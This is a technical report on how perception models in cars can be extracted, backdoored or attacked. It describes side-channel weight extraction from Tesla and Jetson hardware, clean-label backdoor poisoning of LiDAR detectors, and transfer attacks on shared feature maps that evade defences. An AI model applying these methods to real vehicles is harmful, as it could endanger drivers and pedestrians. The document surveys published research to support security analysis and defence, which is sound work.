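Hardware 4 has special protection for neural-network weights. The Autopilot computer downloads the weights in encrypted form, and Tesla's servers send the encrypted key separately. One of the chip's security processors decrypts the key. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected memory area of its neural processor, which runs the networks, and the decrypted weights never leave that area. Even someone with administrator rights on the main processor should therefore be unable to copy them.

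The decryption key is the weak point because, according to Kühnapfel and colleagues, it passes through the security processor's ordinary memory in readable form. They list it among the secrets an attacker can extract. An attacker with this key and the encrypted file should be able to decrypt the weights on another computer without reading the protected memory. The group warns that the attack threatens Tesla's weights in particular, but it does not present any decrypted weights.

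The published work on these Tesla computers describes ways to reach the weights, but presents no copy that could be read and used to compute gradients. Someone could still have such a copy without disclosing it. Researchers might have legal reasons not to publish a carmaker's weights, and a criminal would have no reason to announce having them.

The Tesla networks also process images from the car's own cameras, so their weights would not help an insider attack a system that shares LiDAR feature maps. The studies are relevant because a carmaker would have to protect a cooperative perception model in much the same way. An attacker could try to break this protection on a second-hand computer.

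### What a chip's emissions reveal

Changing a bit in a processor from 0 to 1 or back takes a small amount of energy, so the processor's power use and the electromagnetic field around it depend slightly on the numbers it processes. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures these effects while the processor works normally and infers secret numbers from them. Encrypting the stored weights does not prevent this, because the processor has to decrypt them before calculating with them.

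Suppose a chip multiplies an input by a secret weight, which is either 3 or 5, and its emissions get stronger with the number of ones in the binary result. The attacker enters 3, then 5, and compares the emissions. If the weight is 3, the results are 9 (1001 in binary, with two ones) and 15 (1111, with four), so the emissions are stronger for the second input. If the weight is 5, the results are 15 and 25 (11001, with three ones), so the emissions are weaker for the second input. Some inputs, such as 1 and 2, don't help because both weights give results with the same number of ones.

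A network adds up many such products, one after another:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is an input, $w_j$ is its weight and $s_j$ is the running total. If the attacker knows the input and the previous total, only $w_j$ is unknown. For every plausible value of $w_j$, she predicts how the emissions should vary over many inputs, then keeps the value whose predictions best fit the measurements. She then knows the new total and can continue with the next weight. The measurements are so noisy that she may need millions of them.

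*SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks of this kind and lists what they require. The attacker has to be close to a device that has no countermeasures against such measurements, and usually needs an identical device to practise on. To recover weights, the attacker also has to know the network's inputs and architecture. All the attacks on weights in the survey either recover the architecture first or assume the attacker already knows it.

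### Recognising an architecture

A model's architecture can be much easier to recover than its weights. Each layer takes a certain time to run and produces a characteristic pattern of emissions, so an attacker can learn about the structure without determining any weights.

Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, tested this on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots and cameras. They recorded the emissions of its graphics processor as it ran 15 well-known image-recognition networks, which had 2.5 to 43.3 million parameters each (the weights plus some other numbers set by training). The networks were easy to tell apart, and a single recording was enough to identify one.

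The attacker in this test knows that the device runs one of the 15 networks, so she only has to pick the right one from a list. The researchers also slowed the processor to 76 megahertz, less than a tenth of its top speed. If a carmaker used a published detector, such as PointPillar, an attacker might be able to recognise it this way. A custom design would not be on her list, and she would have to work out its layers one by one. In either case, she would still lack the weights.

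### BarraCUDA and the first layers

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues went on to recover weights from Jetson boards. They say they were the first to do this on a graphics processor using physical side channels. The final version appeared at USENIX Security in 2025.

The group attacked EfficientNetB0, an image-recognition network with 5.3 million parameters. They had to remove the board's heat sink and place a probe beside the chip. They also had to analyse the compiled code to find the order in which it adds up the products. This suggests that compiled layers like those in the Tesla would slow an attacker down rather than stop her.

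| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Measurements needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The larger of the two results covers about 0.2% of the network. At six minutes per weight, extracting all 5.3 million would take one computer about 60 years. A thousand computers could easily divide the work and finish in about three weeks, if the attack worked equally well in every layer. The group considers a full extraction beyond its own means but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

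EfficientNetB0 was designed for devices with limited computing power, and a driving network that handles several cameras and tasks would probably be at least as large. A cooperative perception model also soon exceeds what the group recovered. The feature maps in HEAL, the framework for connecting different perception models, have 64 numbers per cell. A standard layer that calculates 64 new numbers for each cell from a block of three by three cells has

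$$64 \times 64 \times 3 \times 3 = 36{,}864$$

weights. This single layer would have almost four times as many weights as the group recovered from the Jetson Nano.

The 8-bit result is probably more relevant to cars, since Tesla also used 8-bit integers in 2018. The Orin Nano processes four such weights in one step. In the first layer, the group could isolate one weight, which left 256 possible values. In deeper layers, an attacker generally has to guess all four together, from about 4.3 billion combinations. The group suggests choosing inputs that set three of the four products to zero, but has not shown that this works in deeper layers.

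### Why the deeper layers are harder

Horvath and colleagues expected that an attacker would not need more measurements for deeper layers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of *BarraCUDA*'s five authors, reaches a conclusion much less favorable to the attacker. It simulates an attacker with perfect measurements to find out which difficulties come from the networks themselves.

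One difficulty is rounding. In the 16-bit format, the numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 8 and the next product is 0.001 or 0.002, the processor rounds the sum to 8 in both cases, so its emissions are the same and the attacker cannot tell which weight produced them. She needs other inputs for which the rounded sums differ, and for some weights there may be very few.

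Later layers can also be harder to recover because a network gradually discards information. The attacker needs varied inputs to tell weights apart, but although the first layers process varied images, the last may receive only a few different values. She also uses each recovered weight to calculate the totals and inputs for the next ones, so early errors can spoil later results. Horváth and colleagues had found the same problem in the simulations for their survey.

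Qaiss and colleagues could not recover every weight of an eight-layer network exactly, even with 150,000 perfect measurements. They needed far fewer to make a copy that was as accurate as the original. The next table compares the number of perfect measurements needed for such a copy with the number needed to recover the exact key of AES, a common encryption standard.

| Target | Layers | Perfect measurements needed |
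|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image-recognition network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

An accurate copy of the model may be almost as useful to an insider as the original, because she can use its gradients to find a working perturbation even if the weights don't match exactly. The group mentions attacks on neural networks as one use for such a copy, which would serve as a surrogate model.

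The simulation also leaves out most practical difficulties. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million measurements. This is roughly consistent with *BarraCUDA*, where some weights took up to 20 million.

Qaiss and colleagues also criticise earlier researchers for attacking networks with random weights, as *BarraCUDA* did. In their simulation, random weights made the attack harder. The numbers in such a network soon became too large for the 16-bit format, and the attack failed completely in the deeper layers, whereas it got much further in a trained network. Realistic images, which a car's owner could easily supply, also worked better as inputs than random numbers.

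Cooperative perception might make part of the task easier. In an ordinary network, the attacker has to recover the first layers before she can calculate the inputs to the later ones. But a cooperative car transmits its own feature map and accepts those of other cars, so an attacker who owned one could know everything that enters the back end, the half of the model whose gradients she needs, without recovering the encoder. She would still face the problem of depth within the back end, and neither *BarraCUDA* nor the simulations tested a network of this kind.

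Distance may become less of an obstacle too. *Kraken* (2026) reports that an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, leaked electromagnetic signals beyond its immediate surroundings while running a language model. The paper calls this a proof of concept, so it is not evidence that someone could read a perception model from a passing car. It also argues that an attacker often doesn't need all of a model's weights, in which case the size of modern networks would protect them less.

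### Reconstruction from inputs and outputs

An attacker who can run the model might also try to calculate its weights from its responses. This can work because many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Take a network with a single neuron that calculates

$$y = \max(0,\ wx + b)$$

and suppose that $y$ stays at 0 until $x$ reaches 3 and then rises by 2 for every increase of 1 in $x$. The slope shows that $w = 2$. Since $wx + b$ is zero at $x = 3$, $b$ must be $-6$. The attacker has recovered both parameters without opening the computer.

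A larger network has many such bends, and researchers have developed methods to find them and match them to individual neurons. Qaiss and colleagues point out that the fast methods need very precise outputs, typically from 64-bit calculations, and work only on fairly small or simple networks. Rounding to 16 bits hides the exact position of a bend, and the 8-bit integers in the Tesla would obscure it further. Other researchers have combined the two approaches, using electromagnetic measurements to detect when a neuron switches on.

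A perception system's normal output is also a poor source for such calculations. The list of objects contains only boxes that passed the confidence threshold and the filter for duplicates, so small changes inside the network often do not affect the list. An attacker who controls the perception computer could read the network's output before these steps, but she may find it easier to look for the weights in memory.

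She could also train a new network to imitate the old one. This requires many examples and gives her a surrogate model rather than the original weights. Tencent Keen Security Lab tried a method based on this idea on the rain detector but found it too slow at one second per attempt. An owner could still make about 600,000 attempts in a week at that rate, so she might have more success if she can spend that long with the car.

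### What the protections stop

Secure boot mainly protects against altered software. It does not hide the software, so it would not have stopped anyone from reading the unencrypted software image in the 2018 Tesla. It helps keep a model secret only if the car also encrypts the model and releases the key only to approved software. Even then, an attacker who gets past secure boot may obtain the key, as the work on Hardware 4 suggests.

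Encryption protects the model from someone who has only a copy of a software update or a storage chip. But the car must be able to decrypt the model without contacting the manufacturer each time, so it has to contain the means to do so. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend key slots, areas of the chip that can use a key for encryption without letting any software read it. The Hardware 4 keys that Tesla kept in such slots seem to have remained safe. The exposure of the weight key was therefore a flaw in this particular design, which Tesla could presumably correct in a later chip.

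A trusted execution environment protects the model while it runs, as Tesla's protected memory is meant to do. Wang, Muller and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it harder for their attacker to obtain white-box knowledge. They note that such environments have had vulnerabilities, and that protecting a system against an insider who already controls it is still an open research problem.

Side-channel attacks require different measures. Horvath and colleagues suggest shielding the chip, adding noise, randomly changing the order of the multiplications, or mixing the secret numbers with random ones during the calculation. Changing the calculation slows it down, which is a serious drawback for a computer that has to process ten or more frames per second. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access to their devices. That may be practical for a camera on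 a factory wall, but carmakers cannot prevent owners from having physical access to their cars.

Better protection can also hinder safety research. The Berlin researchers broke into Autopilot partly because its security keeps outsiders from camera recordings and other data that could help explain crashes. Kühnapfel and colleagues add that access lets independent researchers look for weaknesses in the networks themselves, and they expect access to become harder to get. If a carmaker locked away its cooperative perception model, outsiders would likewise find it harder to check whether attacks like SOMBRA work on it, unless the carmaker gave them access another way.

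## Can the model leak or be altered in the supply chain?

An attacker who extracts a model from a finished car has to deal with encryption, compiled code and weights rounded to 8 bits. The engineers who train the model use a version without these obstacles, because training requires gradients. A copy from their servers would therefore be more useful to an attacker than most of what she could get from a car.

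Wang, Muller and colleagues give such leaks as another reason to assume a white-box attacker, but they spend only one sentence on the idea and describe no case. They cite *Cyber Threats Facing Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, a 2017 literature review by Parkinson, Ward and colleagues. The review groups published work by vulnerability and countermeasure, and concludes that most of it is reactive. Its abstract mentions neither supply chains nor leaked models. The review also predates the main research on sharing feature maps between cars, so it can support at most the general idea.

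### Who handles the model

The table below follows a perception model through a typical supply chain. A carmaker that trains its own models would combine the supplier's stage with its own.

| Stage | Who could read the weights | Who could change how the model behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | No one, since there are no weights yet | Data providers, labelling firms, and people who place objects where the recording cars drive |
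| Pretrained parts | The publisher, and everyone else if the part is public | The publisher, or someone who swaps the file |
| Training at the supplier | Engineers and server administrators | The same people |
| Integration at the carmaker | Engineers, if the supplier delivers readable weights | Engineers who retrain or convert the model |
| Update server | Administrators, if the file is unencrypted or they have the key | Someone who has the signing key |
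| Workshop | Staff who get past the car's protection | Staff who get past secure boot |

Pretrained parts are networks, or pieces of networks, that someone else has trained. Developers often start from one because it saves time and data. They can test how well it detects objects, but they may know little about how its publisher trained it.

A leak gives the attacker knowledge of the model but doesn't change the cars. The attacker still needs a participating vehicle to send false data and has to compute a perturbation in the short time between frames. Tampering with the model puts a flaw in every car that runs it. Someone who knows the flaw might exploit it without computing gradients, and perhaps without controlling any participating vehicle.

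Signed updates protect against only some kinds of tampering because a valid signature, as with perception messages, does not prove that the content is sound. If someone altered the model during training, the carmaker would sign the flawed version and every car would accept it as genuine.

### What has leaked so far

In September 2023 a Mercedes-Benz employee exposed an access token in his own repository on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. According to *Mercedes-Benz Source Code at Risk*, by the security firm RedHunt Labs, the token gave unrestricted and unmonitored access to all the source code on the company's internal GitHub server. RedHunt Labs found the token on 11 January 2024 and alerted the company through the news site TechCrunch. Mercedes-Benz revoked it on 24 January, 117 days after the exposure began.

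The accessible material included blueprints, design documents, passwords and cloud access keys. RedHunt Labs does not mention perception weights. Companies often store large weight files separately from source code, but a cloud key might have given access to that storage too. The firm doesn't report that anyone copied the code, although copying would be hard to rule out because access was unmonitored. It sells a service for finding such exposures, so it has an interest in making the incident sound serious. SecurityWeek's *Mercedes Source Code Exposed by Leaked GitHub Token* relies on the firm's account, so it does not independently confirm it.

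Employees can also take material with them when they change jobs. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo engineer, had downloaded about 14,000 files before he left. The dispute centred on designs for LiDAR hardware. Uber settled in 2018, and in 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one file, an internal document that tracked the self-driving project's progress.

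The car-parts supplier Valeo accused Nvidia in a 2023 California complaint of benefiting from stolen parking-assistance software. According to Valeo, an engineer who had moved from Valeo to Nvidia shared his screen during a video meeting between the two companies, and his former colleagues recognised their own source code.

The Mercedes-Benz and Valeo cases involve source code, and the Waymo case involves hardware designs and documents. None establishes that someone obtained a perception model's weights. Source code may reveal a network's architecture, but the weights come from running the training code on the company's data. An attacker with only the code would have to train a surrogate model on their own data.

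The cases are still relevant because they show that carmakers and suppliers fail to keep valuable files secret, sometimes through a simple mistake. Mercedes-Benz could revoke the token but could not recall any copies of the files already made.

### One model in many cars

Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, have jointly developed driver-assistance software that could be used in cars from entry-level to premium. AutoTechInsight's *Bosch and CARIAD complete AI-based driving software stack for series production* (2026) describes it as a system for Level 2 functions, including hands-free driving in some situations. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must supervise it. Volkswagen plans to use technology from the project in the ID.EVERY1, a small electric car due to go into production in 2027.

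Both companies now have access to the jointly created intellectual property and data, and each intends to develop the technology further on its own. An attacker who wants the original model could therefore target either one. Because Volkswagen's group includes several brands and Bosch supplies many carmakers, models derived from the same network might end up in cars of different makes. This is a possibility rather than an announced plan, as AutoTechInsight names only the ID.EVERY1 and no customers outside the Volkswagen group. Its report also doesn't mention cars sharing perception data.

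The number of companies that hold a model affects how likely it is to leak. If $n$ companies each have a copy and each has a probability $p$ of leaking it in a given year, the probability of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

provided the leaks are independent. With an invented figure of 1% per company, ten companies would have a combined probability of about 9.6% a year. Over five years it would be about 39%. The true value of $p$ is unknown, but one careless partner is enough to expose a model that the others protect well.

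A leak would not necessarily affect every car that uses software from the same source. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (2022) points out that even cars from one company may run different detection models because their software versions differ. A perturbation computed for one version might fail on another.

However, cooperative perception gives companies a reason to install the same version everywhere. The same paper tested V2X-ViT, an existing fusion network, with feature maps from network types not used in its training, and it missed many objects.

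### Models with a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. For example, a detector might recognise pedestrians reliably but classify them as cars when they carry an object of a certain shape. The carmaker's tests would probably not reveal this, because the test data don't contain the trigger.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering some training examples. In a dirty-label attack, she adds the trigger to pictures or scans of pedestrians and changes their labels to "car", an error that a person reviewing the labels may notice. In a clean-label attack, she adds the trigger only to cars and keeps the correct labels. The model can then learn to treat the trigger as a sign of a car, even when it later appears on a pedestrian.

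Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, tested a clean-label attack on LiDAR detectors for single cars. Their training set consisted of 3,260 frames from KITTI, a public dataset recorded with a real car. They altered

$$\lfloor 0.005 \times 3{,}260 \rfloor = 16$$

of these frames by adding a dense cluster of points to one car in each. They had first optimised the cluster's shape on a surrogate model, so the attack did not require access to the victim detector or control over its training.

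They then continued training PointPillars, a common LiDAR detector, on the altered dataset, starting from a public checkpoint trained on KITTI. For the test, they added the cluster to pedestrians in 100 frames and cyclists in another 100. An attack counted as a full success if the detector missed the original object and reported a car within 3 metres of the cluster. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with a random cluster of the same size.

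| Detector | Cluster | Pedestrian becomes car | Cyclist becomes car | Average | Original object lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Random | 29% | 55% | 42% | 100% |
| PointPillars | Optimised | 63% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| SECOND | Random | 47% | 66% | 56.5% | 84% |
| SECOND | Optimised | 45% | 50% | 47.5% | 74.5% |

Optimisation clearly helped on PointPillars. On SECOND, the random cluster did better, even though Parsons and Li altered 10% of the training frames and counted cars up to 5 metres away. These results include detections with confidence scores as low as 0.1. When the group required a score of 0.5, the optimised cluster succeeded in 25.5% of cases on SECOND and the random one in 8%.

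As the last column shows, even a random cluster made PointPillars lose every pedestrian and cyclist. The backdoor may not be the cause, because an ordinary detector might also fail with 1,000 extra points around a person. Parsons and Li do not report how an unaltered detector responds to the same cluster. Success did rise with the share of altered training frames, which suggests that the backdoor contributes to the false cars, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of the disruption comes from the backdoor.

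The altered PointPillars model was also less accurate on normal data, with its average precision falling from 63.6 to 57.5 out of 100. Parsons and Li attribute this to the additional training, because the model with the random cluster lost even more. But that model was also trained on altered frames, so the comparison can't show whether the frames or the additional training caused the loss. Without a model retrained on clean data, it is unclear whether the backdoor is as inconspicuous as they claim. A carmaker would probably investigate a six-point loss before installing the model.

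All the tests were digital. The cluster behind the 73% result started as a ball 2 metres across, and success rates were low for balls 1.8 metres across or smaller. Parsons and Li also present a design for a device that fits on a bicycle, but they have not built it. It would be only about 0.4 metres wide and is meant to make the cyclist disappear, so the 73% result doesn't apply to it.

### Reaching the training data

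In this scenario, an attacker who doesn't work for a supplier places an object in a public street and waits for recording vehicles to pass it. Bosch and CARIAD collected training data with fleets of up to 1,500 vehicles, some of them from logistics and leasing companies. Such a fleet records many places that nobody can supervise, but its size makes the attack harder. If it recorded ten million frames, 0.5% would be 50,000 frames instead of 16. A smaller share might be enough, but Parsons and Li did not test datasets of that size.

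*MOBA* (2025) uses a different trigger, materials with particular reflective properties, and also works on detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR. *BadFusion* (2024) hides the trigger in the camera image and still alters the three-dimensional detections. According to Parsons and Li, both attacks change labels, so they require more access to the training data than placing an object beside the road does.

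The attack closest to cooperative perception is *BadMDA*, which Chen, Du and colleagues published in 2025. As Parsons and Li describe it, the attacker is a participant who sends manipulated feature maps while the victim's model undergoes domain adaptation, the additional training that teaches a model to use feature maps from a different kind of network. The resulting backdoor makes the model fail to detect objects. The attacker needs to know the victim's architecture and some of its internal data. Parsons and Li consider this knowledge unrealistic for attacks on ordinary driving systems, but an insider in cooperative perception is usually assumed to have it.

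This suggests a risk for the interpreters that translate between different perception models. If a carmaker trained an interpreter on feature maps from a compromised vehicle, it could learn a backdoor even if no one had tampered with either company's original model. The carmaker could reduce the risk by collecting the feature maps from vehicles it controls.

A backdoor might also give an insider a simpler attack than computing a perturbation for each frame. If the trigger were a fixed pattern in a feature map, she could prepare it in advance and send it at the right moment, without needing the model's weights or the victim's latest feature map. But the backdoor would still have to work after fusion with honest vehicles' data, which the experiments on single-car detectors don't test.

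Defences that compare vehicles' reports could also become less reliable. If a physical trigger misled the same detector in several honest cars, they might all report the same error. CAD, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, would have a better chance of detecting the error because its occupancy maps don't depend on the shared detector.

### What carmakers have to do about suppliers

UN Regulation 155 makes the carmaker responsible for cybersecurity risks in its supply chain. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. To get a vehicle type approved, the carmaker needs a certified cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for finding and handling risks throughout a vehicle's life. The carmaker must show how this system manages dependencies on contracted suppliers, service providers and parts of its own organisation.

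The carmaker must also identify and manage supplier-related risks for each vehicle type, and collect the necessary information from its supply chain. The regulation has no direct approval process for suppliers, so the carmaker has to obtain evidence from them, usually through contracts. Many companies organise this work according to the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that carmakers have to consider, including employees who abuse their access, server break-ins, tampering with software before an update, and the extraction of proprietary software from a vehicle. These cover most routes by which a model could leak or change after training. But the regulation contains no specific requirements for training data or neural-network weights, so carmakers have to decide for themselves how to check a purchased model for backdoors.

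Such a check is difficult even for a conscientious carmaker. Parsons and Li point out that most existing methods are for classifiers, which give one answer per input, whereas a LiDAR detector returns a varying number of boxes. Their attack also leaves correct labels in place, so reviewing the labels would not reveal it. Searching for unusually bright reflections would produce many false alarms, because ordinary traffic signs also reflect brightly. Parsons and Li did not test any of these defences.

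## How much can an attacker do without the victim's model?

An insider who can't get the model's weights from a car, a supplier or a public download can still send signed messages. How much the missing weights limit her depends on what the vehicles share. For feature maps, three studies reached very different conclusions.

### Attacks that need no model

In late fusion, an attacker can do as much without the victim's model as with it, because a bounding box means the same to every receiver, whatever network produced it. In an overview of attacks on LiDAR perception, Zhang and colleagues list false object messages as the only kind of attack with no further requirements. Having the model's weights wouldn't help the attacker hide a car either, since she still couldn't remove the boxes sent by honest cars.

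Early fusion is similar, since raw points are positions in space that any detector can read. An attacker can add a car without access to the model, and can hide one with only the ability to run a detector. Zhang and colleagues considered a gradient attack unsuitable here because most detectors first process the points in a way that gradients cannot pass through, and approximating the gradients would take too long for a real-time attack.

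In intermediate fusion, fabricating points usually fails because the honest cars' feature maps outweigh the map made from the fabricated points. To do better, the attacker needs to know which numbers in its feature map to change.

An attacker without the victim's model could use trial and error, sending an altered map, observing the victim's detections, then adjusting the map and trying again. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, rejected this approach because the best methods at the time needed thousands of attempts even on small images. At ten frames per second, 3,000 attempts would take five minutes, and the cars would have moved by then. Newer methods need fewer attempts, but an insider doesn't normally receive the victim's detections.

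The attacker's remaining option is a transfer attack, in which she computes the perturbation on a surrogate model she owns and hopes that it also works on the victim's.

### Why images are easier

Transfer attacks often work on images. Image-recognition networks tend to learn similar patterns from the same pixels, so a change that misleads one may mislead another. With feature maps, the attacker instead changes numbers from inside the network, which another network may use differently.

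Suppose the victim's back end calculates a confidence score from four numbers, with weights of 3, −2, 1 and −4. The attacker may change each number by at most 0.1. If she knows the weights, she lowers the numbers with positive weights and raises the others, so the score falls by

$$0.1 \times (3 + 2 + 1 + 4) = 1.0.$$

Now suppose she has only a surrogate, whose encoder produces the same four kinds of number in a different order. Its back end has the weights −4, 1, 3 and −2. For every scene, the two complete models give exactly the same score. A perturbation computed on the surrogate raises the first and last numbers and lowers the two in between. This also reduces the surrogate's score by 1.0, but it changes the victim's score by

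$$0.1 \times 3 - 0.1 \times (-2) - 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.$$

If the surrogate's feature maps are in a different order from the victim's, the attack fails completely, even though the surrogate detects objects just as well. Tu and colleagues give this example and point out that two networks with the same architecture and training data can end up with different feature maps because they started from different random weights.

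### The first transfer test

Tu and colleagues, then at Uber's self-driving unit, tested this with V2VNet, a cooperative perception model for LiDAR. They used recordings from real self-driving vehicles and simulated what other vehicles in the same scenes would have recorded. They ran a second test with camera images of small objects on a table, as a stand-in for a fleet of drones.

The surrogate had the same architecture and training data as the victim's model, so it was as similar as a separately trained model can be. In the plain transfer attack, the attacker computed the perturbation on this surrogate.

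In the improved version, she also intercepted feature maps from the victim's side and trained the surrogate to produce similar ones. She didn't have the matching sensor data, so she couldn't show the surrogate which map belonged to which scene. Instead, the group trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the victim's maps from the surrogate's:

$$\min_{f',\,g'}\ \max_{D}\ L + \beta\left[\log D(f(x_1)) + \log\big(1 - D(f'(x_2))\big)\right]$$

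Here $f$ is the victim's encoder, $f'$ and $g'$ are the surrogate's encoder and back end, and $L$ is the surrogate's detection error. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a map came from the victim, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the comparison. In this method, called domain adaptation, the discriminator learns to recognise the surrogate's maps, while the surrogate learns to produce maps that the discriminator classifies as the victim's and that still allow it to detect objects.

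These are the results with two participants, one of them the attacker. AP runs from 0 to 100 here, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Vehicles, AP@0.7 | Tabletop objects, AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.19 | 66.28 |
| Plain transfer | 81.31 | 66.21 |
| Transfer with domain adaptation | 72.45 | 42.59 |
| The same, with a further refinement | 71.76 | 35.69 |
| White-box | 7.55 | Below 1 |

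Plain transfer had almost no effect. With domain adaptation, the surrogate attack reduced the victim vehicle's performance by 9.7 points, about 13% of the 74.6-point drop from the white-box attack. In the tabletop test, the surrogate attack caused about 36% of the white-box damage. The attacker could adjust each perturbation 15 times in that test but only once per frame in the vehicle test, which may explain part of the difference.

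An insider could easily get the required samples of the victim's feature maps, since other participants send them to her anyway. But in the test, her surrogate model had the same architecture and training data as the victim's, an advantage she might not have in practice.

Having more honest cars weakened the attacks. The white-box attack reduced AP from 89.93 to 52.31 with four participants, but only from 92.94 to 76.18 with six. Tu and colleagues reported that the transfer attack was significantly weaker than the white-box attack even with few participants. They also retrained the victim on maps containing adversarial perturbations, after which it scored 83.44 under the white-box attack, slightly more than the original model scored without any attack. This defense requires knowing in advance what kind of attack to expect.

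### SOMBRA on four models

Four years later, Wang, Muller and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They computed SOMBRA, their attack on the attention step, on each of four models and used the results against all four. The table gives the share of frames in which the victim detected nothing. The attack is white-box where the row and column show the same model.

| Attack computed on | AttFusion | CoAlign | Where2comm | V2VAM |
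|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 99.95% | 99.85% | 99.66% | 99.71% |
| CoAlign | 99.81% | 99.76% | 99.81% | 99.66% |
| Where2comm | 52.14% | 53.46% | 55.24% | 52.05% |
| V2VAM | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99.95% | 100.00% |

The Where2comm column looks odd because knowing the victim's model seems to have been a disadvantage. An attacker who knew everything about this model blinded the victim in 55.24% of frames, but attackers who knew only one of the other models did so in more than 99%.

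Attacks computed on Where2comm succeeded in 52% to 55% of frames against every model, including Where2comm itself, so it is a poor source of attacks rather than a well-protected victim. Wang, Muller and colleagues suggest that its features or attention patterns may be less general than the other models'. That would explain why the attacks transfer poorly to other models, but not why they also do poorly against Where2comm.

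A more likely explanation is that the search for a perturbation works badly on this model. Where2comm uses only the parts of a feature map that it rates as informative, and this all-or-nothing selection can block gradients, just as rounding can. The group didn't test this, but in another experiment with a larger perturbation, the white-box attack on Where2comm came close to 100% in some settings. The 55.24% is therefore the result of one attack method, not the limit of what a fully informed attacker could achieve.

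Even the weaker perturbations removed about 94% of all objects on average, which is presumably what the group means by more than 90% success for transfer attacks. But the group tested transfer only for the attack that hides every object. A victim that suddenly detects nothing on a busy road has an obvious reason to distrust the shared data. Hiding one particular car would be harder to notice, and the group didn't test whether that attack transfers.

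### Do the four models share a backbone?

The backbone is the part of a detection network that extracts features from the sensor data. If all four models used the same backbone, their feature maps might be similar, and the main obstacle in the earlier study would be much smaller. Wang, Muller and colleagues do not say whether the models shared one.

The evidence is consistent with the four models sharing a backbone, but doesn't prove it. The group used publicly available trained weights from OpenCOOD and tested all four models on OPV2V. Adding a perturbation from one model to a map meant for another also requires the two maps to have the same dimensions. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the source model, as if all four victim models processed the altered maps in much the same way.

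The attack's target may also make transfer easier. In the formula that the group gives for attention, the network multiplies the victim's numbers by the attacker's and adds up the results, without using any weights. The change that raises the attacker's score most is therefore

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(X_v)$$

where $X_v$ is the victim's feature map at that location and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. If the victim's numbers are 2, −1 and 3, the attacker raises her first and third numbers and lowers the second. She needs only the victim's latest map for this, not its model.

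To make the objects disappear, a SOMBRA attacker has to do more than gain attention. The attacker also has to know what input the back end processes as an empty road, and that depends on the model. The formula also can't explain the whole table, because V2VAM uses a different form of attention.

### Pretend Benign

Lin and colleagues tested transfer under more varied conditions. They started from Pretend Benign, a white-box attack they published in 2025 that is designed to evade defences that compare a sender's data with the victim's own observations. The attacker agrees with the victim's observations where the victim has high confidence and deceives it elsewhere.

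| Situation at a location | What the attacker tries to do |
|---|---|
| The victim confidently detects an object | Preserve the detection, to appear honest |
| The victim is unsure, but the combined data confirm an object | Suppress the object |
| The victim is unsure, and the combined data do not confirm an object | Make the false detection stronger |
| Only the attacker detects a real object | Suppress the object |
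| The road is empty, close to the attacker and far from the victim | Invent an object |

This reduced AP@0.3 from 0.91 to 0.54 on OPV2V with V2VNet as the fusion method. FLD, a defence the group had proposed with the original attack, always accepted the attacker's data, although it always rejected four older attacks, including the one by Tu and colleagues.

The attacker needs the victim's model first to find where its predictions are uncertain and then to compute the perturbation. Both steps depend on the particular model. Lin and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one model transferred poorly to another, especially between different backbones.

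### Learning from several surrogates

For the transferable version, the attacker uses five surrogates instead of one. Each surrogate marks the locations that belong to each row of the table above. The attacker treats an object as confidently detected only if all five surrogates mark it that way. A majority is enough for real objects that the victim is unsure about, and one surrogate is enough for most other locations.

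She then computes a single perturbation that works as well as possible on average:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L_s(\delta)$$

$S$ is the number of surrogates, and $L_s$ measures how far the attack falls short of its goals on surrogate $s$. The full formula also discourages perturbations that are large or that affect the surrogates differently. If raising a number lowered an object's score by 3 on one surrogate and raised it by 3 on another, the effects would cancel out and the attacker would leave the number unchanged. The remaining changes help on most of the surrogates and are more likely to help on an unknown model too.

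The group combined two backbones, PointPillars and SECOND, with three fusion methods to get six models. Each model served in turn as the victim, with the other five as surrogates. The attacker had no access to the victim's architecture, weights or detections. The next table shows how much AP@0.3 fell on OPV2V with FLD in place. For comparison, the second column shows how much it would have fallen if the victim had ignored the attacker and so lost her truthful data as well.

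| Victim's model | Attacker ignored | White-box original | Five surrogates | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars + V2VNet | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| PointPillars + AttFusion | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| PointPillars + F-Cooper | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
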